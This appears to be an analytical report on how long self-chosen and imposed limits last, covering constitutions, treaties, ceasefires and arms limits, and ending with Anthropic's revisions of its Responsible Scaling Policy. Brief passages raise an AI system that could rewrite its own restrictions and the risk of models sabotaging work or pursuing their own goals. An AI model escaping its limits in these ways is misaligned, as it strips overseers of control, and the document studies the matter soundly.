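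The plan is a good example of a limit that lasts without being binding. The researchers did not assign it at random, so the people who joined may have been the ones most willing to save. The design also makes the limit easy to keep, because the first sacrifice comes later, take-home pay never falls, and a member who does nothing stays in. Leaving takes little effort, but many people never get round to it.

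Limits that last through inertia depend on people not reconsidering them. Inertia would not keep an employee in a savings plan if he compared it with the alternatives every day, or keep a government in its treaties if one of its departments regularly looked for treaties to leave. Much the same is true of a company that reviews its commitments before each new product.

### Enforcers stronger than the people they bind

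In the other experiments, someone else enforced the limit. The bank kept the savings locked, researchers sent the smokers' deposits to charity, and a computer deducted the fine for defecting. The participants could not overrule any of them. The results therefore show what happens when people give someone else the power to lift a limit and cannot take it back, as a gambler does when he signs up to a ban.

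If one of the Philippine savers bought the bank, her money would still be in a locked account, but she could tell the manager to open it. We could learn little about how long she would leave it there from the lock's effect on ordinary customers. A government that can replace its judges and an AI system that can rewrite its own restrictions are in a similar position.

The experiments were also too short and too small to test a power shift. None of the students became rich enough in three weeks to ignore a penalty of $2 a day, and the smokers gained no influence over the laboratory that tested them. A researcher could test part of this by raising the reward for breaking a limit each round while keeping the penalty fixed, and comparing people who chose the limit with people who did not. The test would be only partial because participants would still need the researcher's permission to get out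 of the limit.

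## How long chosen and imposed limits last across many states

Unlike the savers and smokers in these experiments, states can replace the judges who restrain them, outlast an occupying army or leave a treaty. Their limits also run for decades, so researchers can measure how long each one lasts. But researchers cannot assign constitutions or ceasefires at random, and a country under an imposed constitution has often just lost a war, which would shorten the life of most constitutions.

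### Constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, listed 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006. They counted a constitution as ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment rules. Using survival analysis, which let them include the 192 constitutions still in force, they estimated that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and that 19% reach 50. In their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, they put the median lifespan at 19 years. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, found that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions had reached age 100.

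Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted much longer. One with fairly easy amendment rules had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one with fairly hard rules. Elkins and colleagues' explanation is that an ambitious president has no need to discard a constitution that stands in his way if he can amend it.

A limit can end while the constitution that contained it survives. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have kept Getúlio Vargas from running again in 1938, so he replaced it in 1937. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia instead won amendments that let them seek another term. All of them got past the limit, but only Vargas's act counts as the end of a constitution.

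Mexico's 1917 constitution limited presidents to one term, but Congress amended it in 1927 so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could run again. He won, but an assassin killed him before he took office, and Congress restored the full ban in 1933. Elkins and colleagues nonetheless give Mexico as a case where the limit held, because its constitution allows a president only one term, and the data show only that the constitution survived throughout.

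These figures therefore measure how long documents last, and are a poor guide to whether their limits bind anyone. They do suggest that a limit nobody can adjust may bring down the whole constitution. That is uncertain, because politicians who trust each other may both agree on easy amendment rules and have less reason to replace the constitution. The researchers allowed for wars, coups, wealth and ethnic divisions, but had no measure of trust.

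### Constitutions written under occupation

*Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, identifies 107 military occupations since 1816, 26 of which led to a total of 42 new constitutions. These constitutions had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. Few outlived the occupation, and half of those that did lasted no more than two years after it. *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue*, by Elkins, gives a life expectancy of only 5 years, excluding the years under occupation.

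Their explanation is that a constitution normally has no outside enforcer. It lasts if citizens and politicians will act together against a ruler who breaks it. The text helps them agree on what counts as a breach. While an occupier enforces the constitution, they have little reason to organize. Cuba's first constitution after independence gave the United States a right to intervene if Cuban democracy failed. Cuban factions then refused to compromise, and each tried to get the Americans to intervene on its side.

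The count of 42 includes some constitutions that no occupier imposed, because it covers any that a country adopted within three years of the occupation's end. One is Mexico's 1867 constitution, which republicans restored after defeating and executing the emperor France had installed. It lasted fifty years, and cases like this make imposed constitutions look more durable than they were.

Constitutions drafted under occupation look less durable partly because defeat and internal conflict shorten the life of any constitution. When Elkins and colleagues allowed for such factors in 2007, they found no detectable difference between constitutions drafted under occupation and others, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

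Their 2009 book, as Friedman (2014) summarizes it in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, attributes the instability of occupation constitutions partly to how few local groups helped make them. Dictators can exclude people from the process too. In the 2007 analysis, publicly ratified constitutions lasted longer in democracies but not in autocracies. A constitution's survival may depend on whether the people living under it had a say in it, rather than on whether foreigners wrote it.

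Japan's constitution is the best-known exception. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the American occupation, gave his staff a week in February 1946 to draft it. Japanese officials then won several changes, including a second chamber of parliament. In *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, Law (2013) questions whether the constitution should count as imposed.

Elkins and colleagues think Japan's postwar constitution lasted because both sides of Japanese politics risked losing something if they reopened it. Many conservatives wanted to change Article 9, which renounces war and forbids armed forces, but they never had the two-thirds of parliament they needed. The Socialists could block them, but were too weak to abolish the monarchy. In 2008 the researchers expected an amendment within a few years, but there had been none by 2025. Article 9 now restricts Japan less than it once did, though.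 The government set up the Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and in 2014 the cabinet decided that they could help defend an ally in some circumstances.

### Ceasefires

When outsiders press two armies to stop fighting, at least one of them may believe it could have gained more by continuing. An army that expects to win 70% of a disputed territory might settle for 50% because a great power threatens to cut off its weapons. Once the threat has passed, that army has a reason to start again, which it would not have if it had fought to a standstill and expected no more than 50%.

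Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, tested this idea on wars between states and found that ceasefires reached under third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Wars between states are rare, so a few pairs of repeat enemies, such as Israel and its neighbors, can strongly influence the result. According to *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2019), some studies find that pressure shortens peace and others find that it makes no difference.

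Outsiders can also help a peace to last. *Peace Time* (Fortna, 2004) found that ceasefires between states lasted longer when they had stronger terms, such as demilitarized zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes. Because enemies might agree to strong terms only where peace was going to be easy, Fortna controlled for signs of how hard each peace would be to keep, such as the enemies' history of conflict and whether one side had clearly won.

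Evidence from civil wars supports the same conclusion. Walter, in *Committing to Peace*, reports that only a third of negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992 produced a settlement that both sides carried out. The two sides almost always went back to war unless a third party enforced or verified the terms. A rebel army that disarms can no longer punish the government for breaking its promises, so it faces the same problem as a declining state. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace Endures*, finds no consensus on what makes peace last, but cites research that links durable settlements to third-party guarantees.

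These findings are consistent if outside pressure works only while the outsider stays. A great power that forces a ceasefire and then withdraws, like a departing occupier, leaves behind a limit that one side resents and nobody enforces. Peacekeepers stay, usually with both sides' consent. A chosen limit with an outside enforcer may therefore last longer than a chosen or imposed limit without one. None of these studies compares chosen and imposed limits that have the same enforcer, so they can't show how much the choice itself adds.

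### Pledges to fight

*Untied Hands* (Reiter 2025) argues that states mostly avoid tying their hands, through outside enforcement or in other ways, when they promise to go to war. They want to be able to stay out of a war that turns out to be a mistake, even if this makes their threats less believable.

Reiter's *Introduction* lists five devices that Schelling and later writers thought states used to commit themselves to fight, and summarizes the evidence since 1945 on each.

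| Device | How it would commit a state | What Reiter finds |
|---|---|---|
| Brinkmanship | A crisis might turn into war by accident | This almost never happened, and fear of it almost never won concessions |
| Alliance treaties | Staying out of an ally's war would break the treaty | Every treaty has wording that lets members stay out |
| Small forces abroad | Their deaths would force the government to respond | Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send troops to Europe for this purpose |
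| A "mad" leader | He might carry out a suicidal threat | Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon feigned madness without success |
| Automatic retaliation | A computer would start the war | No state has given a computer this power |

The evidence from treaties is stronger than the evidence from the absence of accidental wars. Anyone can read a treaty and check whether its wording leaves a way out. But even if 30 crises had each carried a 2% risk of accidental war, there would have been a 55% chance that none of them led to one. Reiter partly addresses this problem by also examining what leaders intended and whether their opponents gave way.

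In the chapter *The Flexibility of America's Cold War Alliances*, Reiter shows that members of three alliances repeatedly used their treaties' flexible wording to justify staying out of conflicts. Vietnam was the exception. In 1964, President Johnson believed that the Manila Pact, a defense treaty for Southeast Asia, obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam, although the treaty's wording would have let him stay out.

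Reiter disputes Fearon's argument that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands to sinking costs. Reiter's view is hard to reconcile with *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), in which Fuhrmann and Sechser treated an alliance treaty as a case of tied hands and nuclear weapons stationed on an ally's territory as a sunk cost. They found that having a nuclear-armed ally helped to protect a country from attack, but that stationing the ally's nuclear weapons there added no protection.

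Reiter can explain the first finding without assuming that alliances tie their members' hands. He thinks alliances deter attacks because members prepare together in peacetime and so become stronger. The second finding is harder to reconcile with his view that states prefer sunk costs because these make a commitment more believable without reducing flexibility.

Reiter does not claim that states never tie their hands, or that they avoid it in other matters, such as writing constitutions. The danger he describes is being dragged into a disastrous war. A promise not to attack carries less of that danger, so states may be more willing to make it binding. But if states value flexibility in general, they will tend to choose limits they can lift. Comparing chosen and imposed limits would then partly mean comparing loose limits with tight ones.

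### Treaties that states keep

Reiter also reports no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2018 that states fulfilled their alliance commitments when war came 66% of the time before 1945, but only 22% of the time from 1945 to 2003. Both findings can be true if treaties have become so loosely worded that a state can disappoint its ally without clearly violating the treaty.

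States also rarely leave treaties. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements since 1945. That is fewer than three withdrawals for every ten treaties, and many of the treaties had dozens of members. Most members had chosen these limits, and many could have left by giving notice. But we can't tell from a count of withdrawals whether the members that stayed were content with the treaty, afraid of the consequences of leaving, or quietly ignoring it.

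Downs and colleagues suspected that states comply mainly because they sign treaties they would have kept anyway. Jana von Stein tested this in 2005 on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that countries that accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein pointed out that these countries already differed from the others when they accepted it. When she modeled the decision to accept together with later behavior, allowing for unmeasured causes of both, most of the article's apparent effect disappeared.

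Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about those unmeasured causes. They instead matched countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that had not, and still found that accepting it reduced restrictions. But researchers can match countries only on what they can measure, so matching might not reveal that a government accepted the article because it had already decided to keep payments free.

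In 2009 Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren came closer to testing whether the promise binds. They studied countries whose government had moved to the left or right of the one that made the promise. The later government might well not have accepted the article, so its compliance is harder to explain by selection. They found that accepting the article still made restrictions less likely.

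This is better evidence of a binding limit, because some of these governments may have wanted to break the promise. But party positions are only a rough guide to what a government wants. Also, most countries that accepted the article needed foreign lenders and investors, who would have noticed new restrictions. A country that no longer needed their money would have less reason to keep the promise.

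## Five arms limits and how they ended

Counts of treaties rarely show whether a government wanted to break the ones it kept. The history of a single limit can show more, because governments leave behind orders, letters and budgets. The histories of five arms limits show who set each one, who could lift it, what the state had to give up to lift it, and what happened when the state wanted to exceed it.

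### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany in June 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Soldiers had to enlist for twelve years, so that Germany couldn't build up a reserve by training new men every year. Only the Allies, or the council of the League of Nations once Germany had joined it, could lawfully relax these terms.

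Allied inspectors supervised the destruction of millions of rifles and tens of thousands of guns. Germany started evading the treaty almost at once. In 1922 its shipyards opened an office in the Netherlands to keep designing submarines, and from 1925 its army trained pilots at a secret airfield in the Soviet Union. These programs preserved skills but were small, and in 1930 Germany still had almost no air force.

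The Allied inspectors left Germany in January 1927, and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, five years ahead of schedule. In December 1932 the main Allied powers accepted in principle that Germany had equal rights in armaments. Hitler became chancellor the next month. That changed the kind of government Germany had, but earlier German governments had also wanted a bigger army, and the penalty for building one had been shrinking for years.

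In March 1935 Hitler revealed that Germany had an air force, brought back conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. Britain protested, and in the same note asked whether its foreign secretary was still welcome in Berlin. The League's council condemned Germany but imposed no penalty.

Hitler also broke limits that Germany had chosen, so his breach of the Versailles limits is weaker evidence than it seems that states throw off imposed limits as soon as they can. In the Locarno treaties of 1925, Germany freely accepted the ban on troops in the Rhineland, which Versailles had first imposed. In May 1935 Hitler promised to respect treaties that Germany had signed voluntarily, including Locarno, but ten months later he sent troops into the Rhineland. In June 1935 he also agreed with Britain to limit the German navy to 35% of the size of Britain's. He renounced that agreement in April 1939,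 before his fleet had reached the cap. It had lasted less than four years, compared with almost sixteen on paper for the imposed limit on the army.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries would build no new battleships for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons. The three largest navies scrapped or canceled dozens of ships.

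Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading its delegates' telegrams and knew they would give way. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size, but many Japanese officers thought they needed 70% to beat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, accepted 60% because the navy was already taking about a third of the national budget and, without a treaty, the United States could outbuild Japan by a much wider margin. The Americans and British also promised not to build new fortifications in Guam, the Philippines or Hong Kong.

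Japan chose the limit, but much of its navy felt that foreigners had imposed it. By 1934 that faction had pushed many of the treaty's supporters out of senior posts.

Any party could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, after the Americans and British refused to let it have an equal fleet, and it did not reverse its decision during the notice period. The delay warned the other navies but also gave Japan time to prepare, and its designers were already working on the *Yamato*. Construction began in 1937, and the ship, which displaced nearly twice the treaty's limit, joined the fleet in December 1941.

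Japan paid no fine and lost no deposit when it left the treaty, but its departure also freed the United States from the limits. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70%. Japanese planners estimated in 1941 that their fleet, then about 70% as strong as the American one, would fall to about 30% by 1944. Japan had made itself the kind of declining state that Fearon describes, and its leaders used the expected decline as an argument for attacking in 1941. With hindsight, leaving the treaty hurt Japan far more than it helped, but the prospect of such harm restrains a government only if the government foresees it.

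### Pauses in nuclear testing

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year from the start of test-ban talks, unless the Soviet Union tested. The talks opened on October 31, but the Soviet Union continued testing. A week later Eisenhower complained about this in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), but the United States kept to the pause. The Soviet Union soon stopped testing as well.

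Both sides kept the right to end the pause in nuclear testing. In August 1959 Moscow promised not to test unless the Western powers did, in which case it would "be free of this pledge", the New Zealand Press Association's *ATOM TESTS* reported. That December Eisenhower, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to announce any resumption first. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Eisenhower in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* that he had ordered preparations for a small series of tests from February 1960 and a larger one by the middle of that year.

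On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began two days later. It set off about 50 explosions so quickly that it must have planned them for months while still negotiating, according to the University of Groningen's *Approaches toward world peace*. It had pledged not to test again unless the West did so first. Moscow justified resuming by citing France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960 but had never joined the pause.

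The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) records the American view that Moscow almost certainly expected resuming nuclear tests to hurt its reputation, but may have hoped that neutral countries, afraid of war, would press the West to negotiate. Kennedy ended the American pause on September 5 (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). Some of his officials had wanted to end it anyway. Burr and Montford (2003) describe how advocates of small battlefield weapons had pressed both Eisenhower and Kennedy to let them test.

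The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept it, but it was a shallow limit because they could still test underground, as the United States did hundreds of times.

Congress started the current American pause in nuclear testing in 1992. Its law banned underground tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the ban, and no American statute has forbidden testing since. The United States also signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, and the treaty has never come into force. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) puts the time needed to resume testing at 24 to 36 months. Safety and environmental rules account for more of that delay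 than engineering, and a president can waive them by declaring a national emergency.

The pause has lasted 34 years, but for most of that time the United States had little reason to test, and nobody in the White House was trying to end the pause. The country had carried out 1,054 tests, compared with China's 45. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that a new round would mainly help Russia and China catch up.

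That may have changed in October 2025, when President Trump wrote that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries and that the process would "begin immediately" (Axios, *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs*, 2025). His officials disagreed about what he meant. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "system tests" without a nuclear explosion (Kyiv Post, *‘We Are Only Country Doesn’t Test’*). But in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States "will return to testing" (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) describes an internal plan from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, to carry out the order before the end of 2028.

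The United States had not resumed nuclear testing by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. On September 30, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of other countries' nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In October, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) still described resumption as a threat that faced substantial opposition from Congress and the public.

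A year without a test is weak evidence that the pause has withstood a president who wants to end it. If preparations take 24 to 36 months and began with the order, the first full test would come between October 2027 and October 2028, which fits the plan Kimball describes.

The words "on an equal basis" are an escape clause, and nobody can check whether its condition is met. DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, said the president was referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests, and accused China of one on June 22, 2020. China denies it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, explains that the international monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. The network recorded two far smaller events that day and couldn't determine their cause. A state can also muffle a blast by setting it off in a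 large cavity. In rock, this reduces the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so 400 tons would look like 10 or 20. Inspectors could visit the site if the test ban treaty were in force, but it can't come into force until the United States, China and seven other states ratify it.

Russia has also kept the option to resume testing. According to AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, it revoked its ratification in 2023 but promised not to test unless the United States did first. The Soviet Union had made much the same promise in 1959.

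### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, even for retaliation against a biological attack, and would confine its research to defense. He later extended the decision to toxins. He asked no other country for anything in return, and any president could have reversed the decision with another order.

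Nixon didn't think he was giving up much by renouncing biological weapons. Germs act slowly, and the wind can carry them back to the troops who released them. He told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would answer with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are also cheap, so by developing them the United States risked showing poorer countries how to threaten it.

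Between 1971 and 1973 the Army destroyed its stocks, mostly at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. This did not foreclose making the weapons again, because a laboratory can regrow bacteria from a small sample and the scientists still knew how to do the work. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that Nixon had ordered destroyed. Closing the factories probably did more to prevent a return to the weapons than destroying the stocks did. The government turned Pine Bluff's production plant into a toxicology center and part of Fort Detrick, the main laboratory, into a cancer center, so few people still had jobs that depended on making the weapons.

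The limit became harder to lift after Nixon set it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A member can leave with three months' notice, but in 1990 Congress also made it a crime to develop or possess these weapons, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A president who wanted them today would have to persuade Congress to repeal that law, or break it in secret.

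The Soviet Union also joined the treaty voluntarily, but broke it from the start. Its secret weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so cheating carried little risk. Voluntary membership can't explain American restraint, because both countries joined voluntarily. The better explanation is that the United States had decided the weapons were of little use, while the Soviet Union still wanted them.

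American restraint didn't reassure Soviet officials either, because none of them had seen the empty American factories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, believed for years that the Americans were hiding a biological weapons program of their own. In December 1991 he toured Pine Bluff and other American sites and found no sign of one. He defected the following year.

### Article 9 of Japan's constitution

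American officials wrote Article 9 of Japan's constitution in 1946, and within a few years their government regretted it. When the Korean War began in 1950, General MacArthur ordered Japan to set up a "police reserve" of 75,000 men to replace the American troops he was sending to Korea. American officials then pressed for a much larger force. Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru refused, citing the constitution and public opinion, much as Schelling's negotiator points to Congress. In 1953 Nixon, then vice president, went to Tokyo and called the article a mistake. From then on, only the Japanese could have been keeping the limit in place.

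Amending the article takes two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum, but reinterpreting it has been much easier. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional, so the interpretation has rested largely with the cabinet's legal office. For decades that office held that Japan could not fight to defend an ally. In 2013 Prime Minister Abe Shinzō put a diplomat who disagreed in charge of it, much as the early Stuart kings had replaced uncooperative judges. The cabinet adopted the looser reading a year later.

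Japan also set its own limits. In 1976 the cabinet capped defense spending at 1% of national output. Another cabinet dropped the cap in 1987, but spending stayed close to 1% for three more decades. In 2022 the government decided to raise spending to 2% and to buy missiles that could hit bases in other countries, without amending Article 9.

The article now faces its most serious challenge. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae wants to amend it, and in February 2026 her Liberal Democratic Party won two-thirds of the lower house on its own. But according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026), her coalition has no majority in the upper house, so it needs opposition votes. The coalition parties also disagree on what to change. Takaichi's party would keep the present wording and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, while its partner,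 the Japan Innovation Party, would delete the ban on armed forces and provide for a national defense force. Takaichi wants a proposal in sight by her party's convention in February 2027. On November 3, the constitution's 80th anniversary, about 14,000 people gathered outside parliament to defend it, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026).

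Sakaiya (2026) observes in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* that voters broadly support the military buildup but don't share the government's view that Article 9 needs amending. Reinterpretation may help explain this, since voters have little reason to change the text if governments can get most of the forces they want under it. Article 9's wording has lasted partly because it now forbids much less than it seems to.

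### Chosen and imposed limits compared

Article 9 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that chosen limits last longer than imposed ones. Foreigners wrote it, and its wording has been in force for 79 years. The pause of 1958, which both sides chose, lasted less than three years. Versailles was formally in force about a year longer than the Washington treaty, although Germany was cheating for most of the time Versailles applied.

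The two long American limits are the best support for the claim. But presidents saw little use in biological weapons or, until recently, in new nuclear tests, so they had little reason to abandon either limit. The five cases show that a self-imposed limit can fail quickly once a government wants to be rid of it, but five famous cases can't establish how long such limits usually last.

The longer a weapon took to replace, the longer destroying it delayed rearmament. The *Yamato* took four years to build, while a laboratory can grow anthrax in days. Short-range nuclear weapons fall in between. In 1991 the first President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy thousands of them, and the Soviet Union promised to do the same. DiNanno says that Russia ignored that promise and expanded its stock, and he lists building new short-range nuclear weapons among the United States'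 current options.

Advance notice of withdrawal gave other countries time to prepare but didn't keep Japan in the naval treaty. The Soviet Union gave two days' warning in 1961, which left the Americans rushing to catch up. Domestic support did more than notice to preserve a limit. Since the 1950s, Japanese voters and opposition parties have protected the wording of Article 9 from governments that wanted to change it. They have had less success protecting its meaning, because the cabinet can reinterpret the article without asking them.

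| Limit | Who set it | Who could lift it | What lifting it cost | What happened when the state wanted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German forces, 1919 | The Allies | The Allies, later the League's council | Invasion at first, little by 1935 | Germany cheated in secret, then openly threw the limit off |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five navies by agreement | Any party, with two years' notice | It freed the United States to build | Japan gave notice and left |
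| Nuclear test pause, 1958 | Each side for itself | Either side alone | Some loss of reputation | The Soviet Union prepared in secret and resumed in 1961 |
| US nuclear test pause, 1992 | Congress, then successive presidents | The president, since 1998 | Two to three years' preparation, and probably rivals' tests | The president ordered tests in 2025, with no nuclear explosion by October 2026 |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | The president | The president at first, now Congress | Little at first, now a change in criminal law and leaving a treaty | No president is known to have wanted them back |
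| Article 9, 1946 | American occupiers, with Japanese changes | Parliament and voters for the wording, the cabinet for the meaning | A two-thirds vote and a referendum, or a new interpretation | Governments reinterpreted it and left the text alone |

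## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies mostly limit themselves through published policies that they can rewrite, much as President Nixon gave up biological weapons with an announcement that any later president could have reversed. The policy with the longest record is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic lists eight versions of it between September 2023 and May 2026.

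### The pledge to pause

Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to match its safeguards to what its models could do. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company needed stricter protection against misuse and theft. It grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

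The pledge had an escape clause, which Anthropic later widened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, compares the two versions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

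The emergency described in the first wording might never have happened. The second wording required only one careless rival, which ordinary competition was likely to produce. Under both wordings, Anthropic itself judged whether the condition was met.

Smaller revisions also loosened Anthropic's policy. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the second version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said this would avoid rushed tests, which is reasonable. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

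The pledge still seems to have changed what the company did. Anthropic (2026) says it led the company to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and reports that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy.

### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The old policy also listed protecting a model's weights from theft by hostile states as Anthropic's own commitment, but the new one lists it only as a recommendation. As Williams and Freund read the new policy, Anthropic will adopt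 stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

A limit that depends on having a lead restricts a company most when it is strongest relative to its rivals, which is when outside penalties tend to be weakest. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has a clear lead, and leads in this industry don't last long.

The company has replaced the pledge with a published list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund point out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard.

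Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had done less than the company hoped. Third, it thought it might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. The research organization RAND had described its own strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

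The timing fits the condition that a limit holds as long as lifting it hurts the agent more than keeping it. Anthropic kept the pledge while the required safeguards were manageable, and dropped it before those safeguards could have forced a long pause. Two weeks before version 3.0, it had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model had crossed that threshold, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the old threshold.

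Three more revisions followed that spring. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the new threshold and stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This added no restriction, since any company can do the same. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors, so the change gave people outside the company's management a say in reviews, but not in whether to release a model. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

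### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped devise such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He argues that the company was always free to revise its policy and that he never meant it mainly to bring about a voluntary pause. He wanted it to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give lawmakers something to copy. He also thinks a rigid pledge can distort a company's judgment. If declaring a model dangerous would severely harm the company, the people who assess the model have a reason to conclude it is safe.

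Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe it was bound. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

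Mowshowitz argues that people relied on Anthropic's pledge and that the company benefited from their trust. He and Habryka both think the company should admit that it broke a promise and accept the damage to its credibility, though neither thinks it should have kept an unworkable policy just because it had promised to.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change to Anthropic's pledge to pause, but came to accept much of it. They expect the company to be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because the pledge had made doing so more damaging to its reputation. But they had always doubted that it would pause. They think that keeping the pledge and then using its escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest change to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but note that Anthropic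 still largely assesses its own work.

Karnofsky is right that the policy didn't bind Anthropic, since the company could revise it, but as the critics say, many people thought it was binding. In Law's terms, the pledge succeeded more as a persuasive commitment than as an effective one. Karnofsky's point about distorted judgment is a good one, but it also supports a different remedy, letting someone outside the company decide when a model has crossed a threshold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic answers that no well-established organizations exist to do this more widely.

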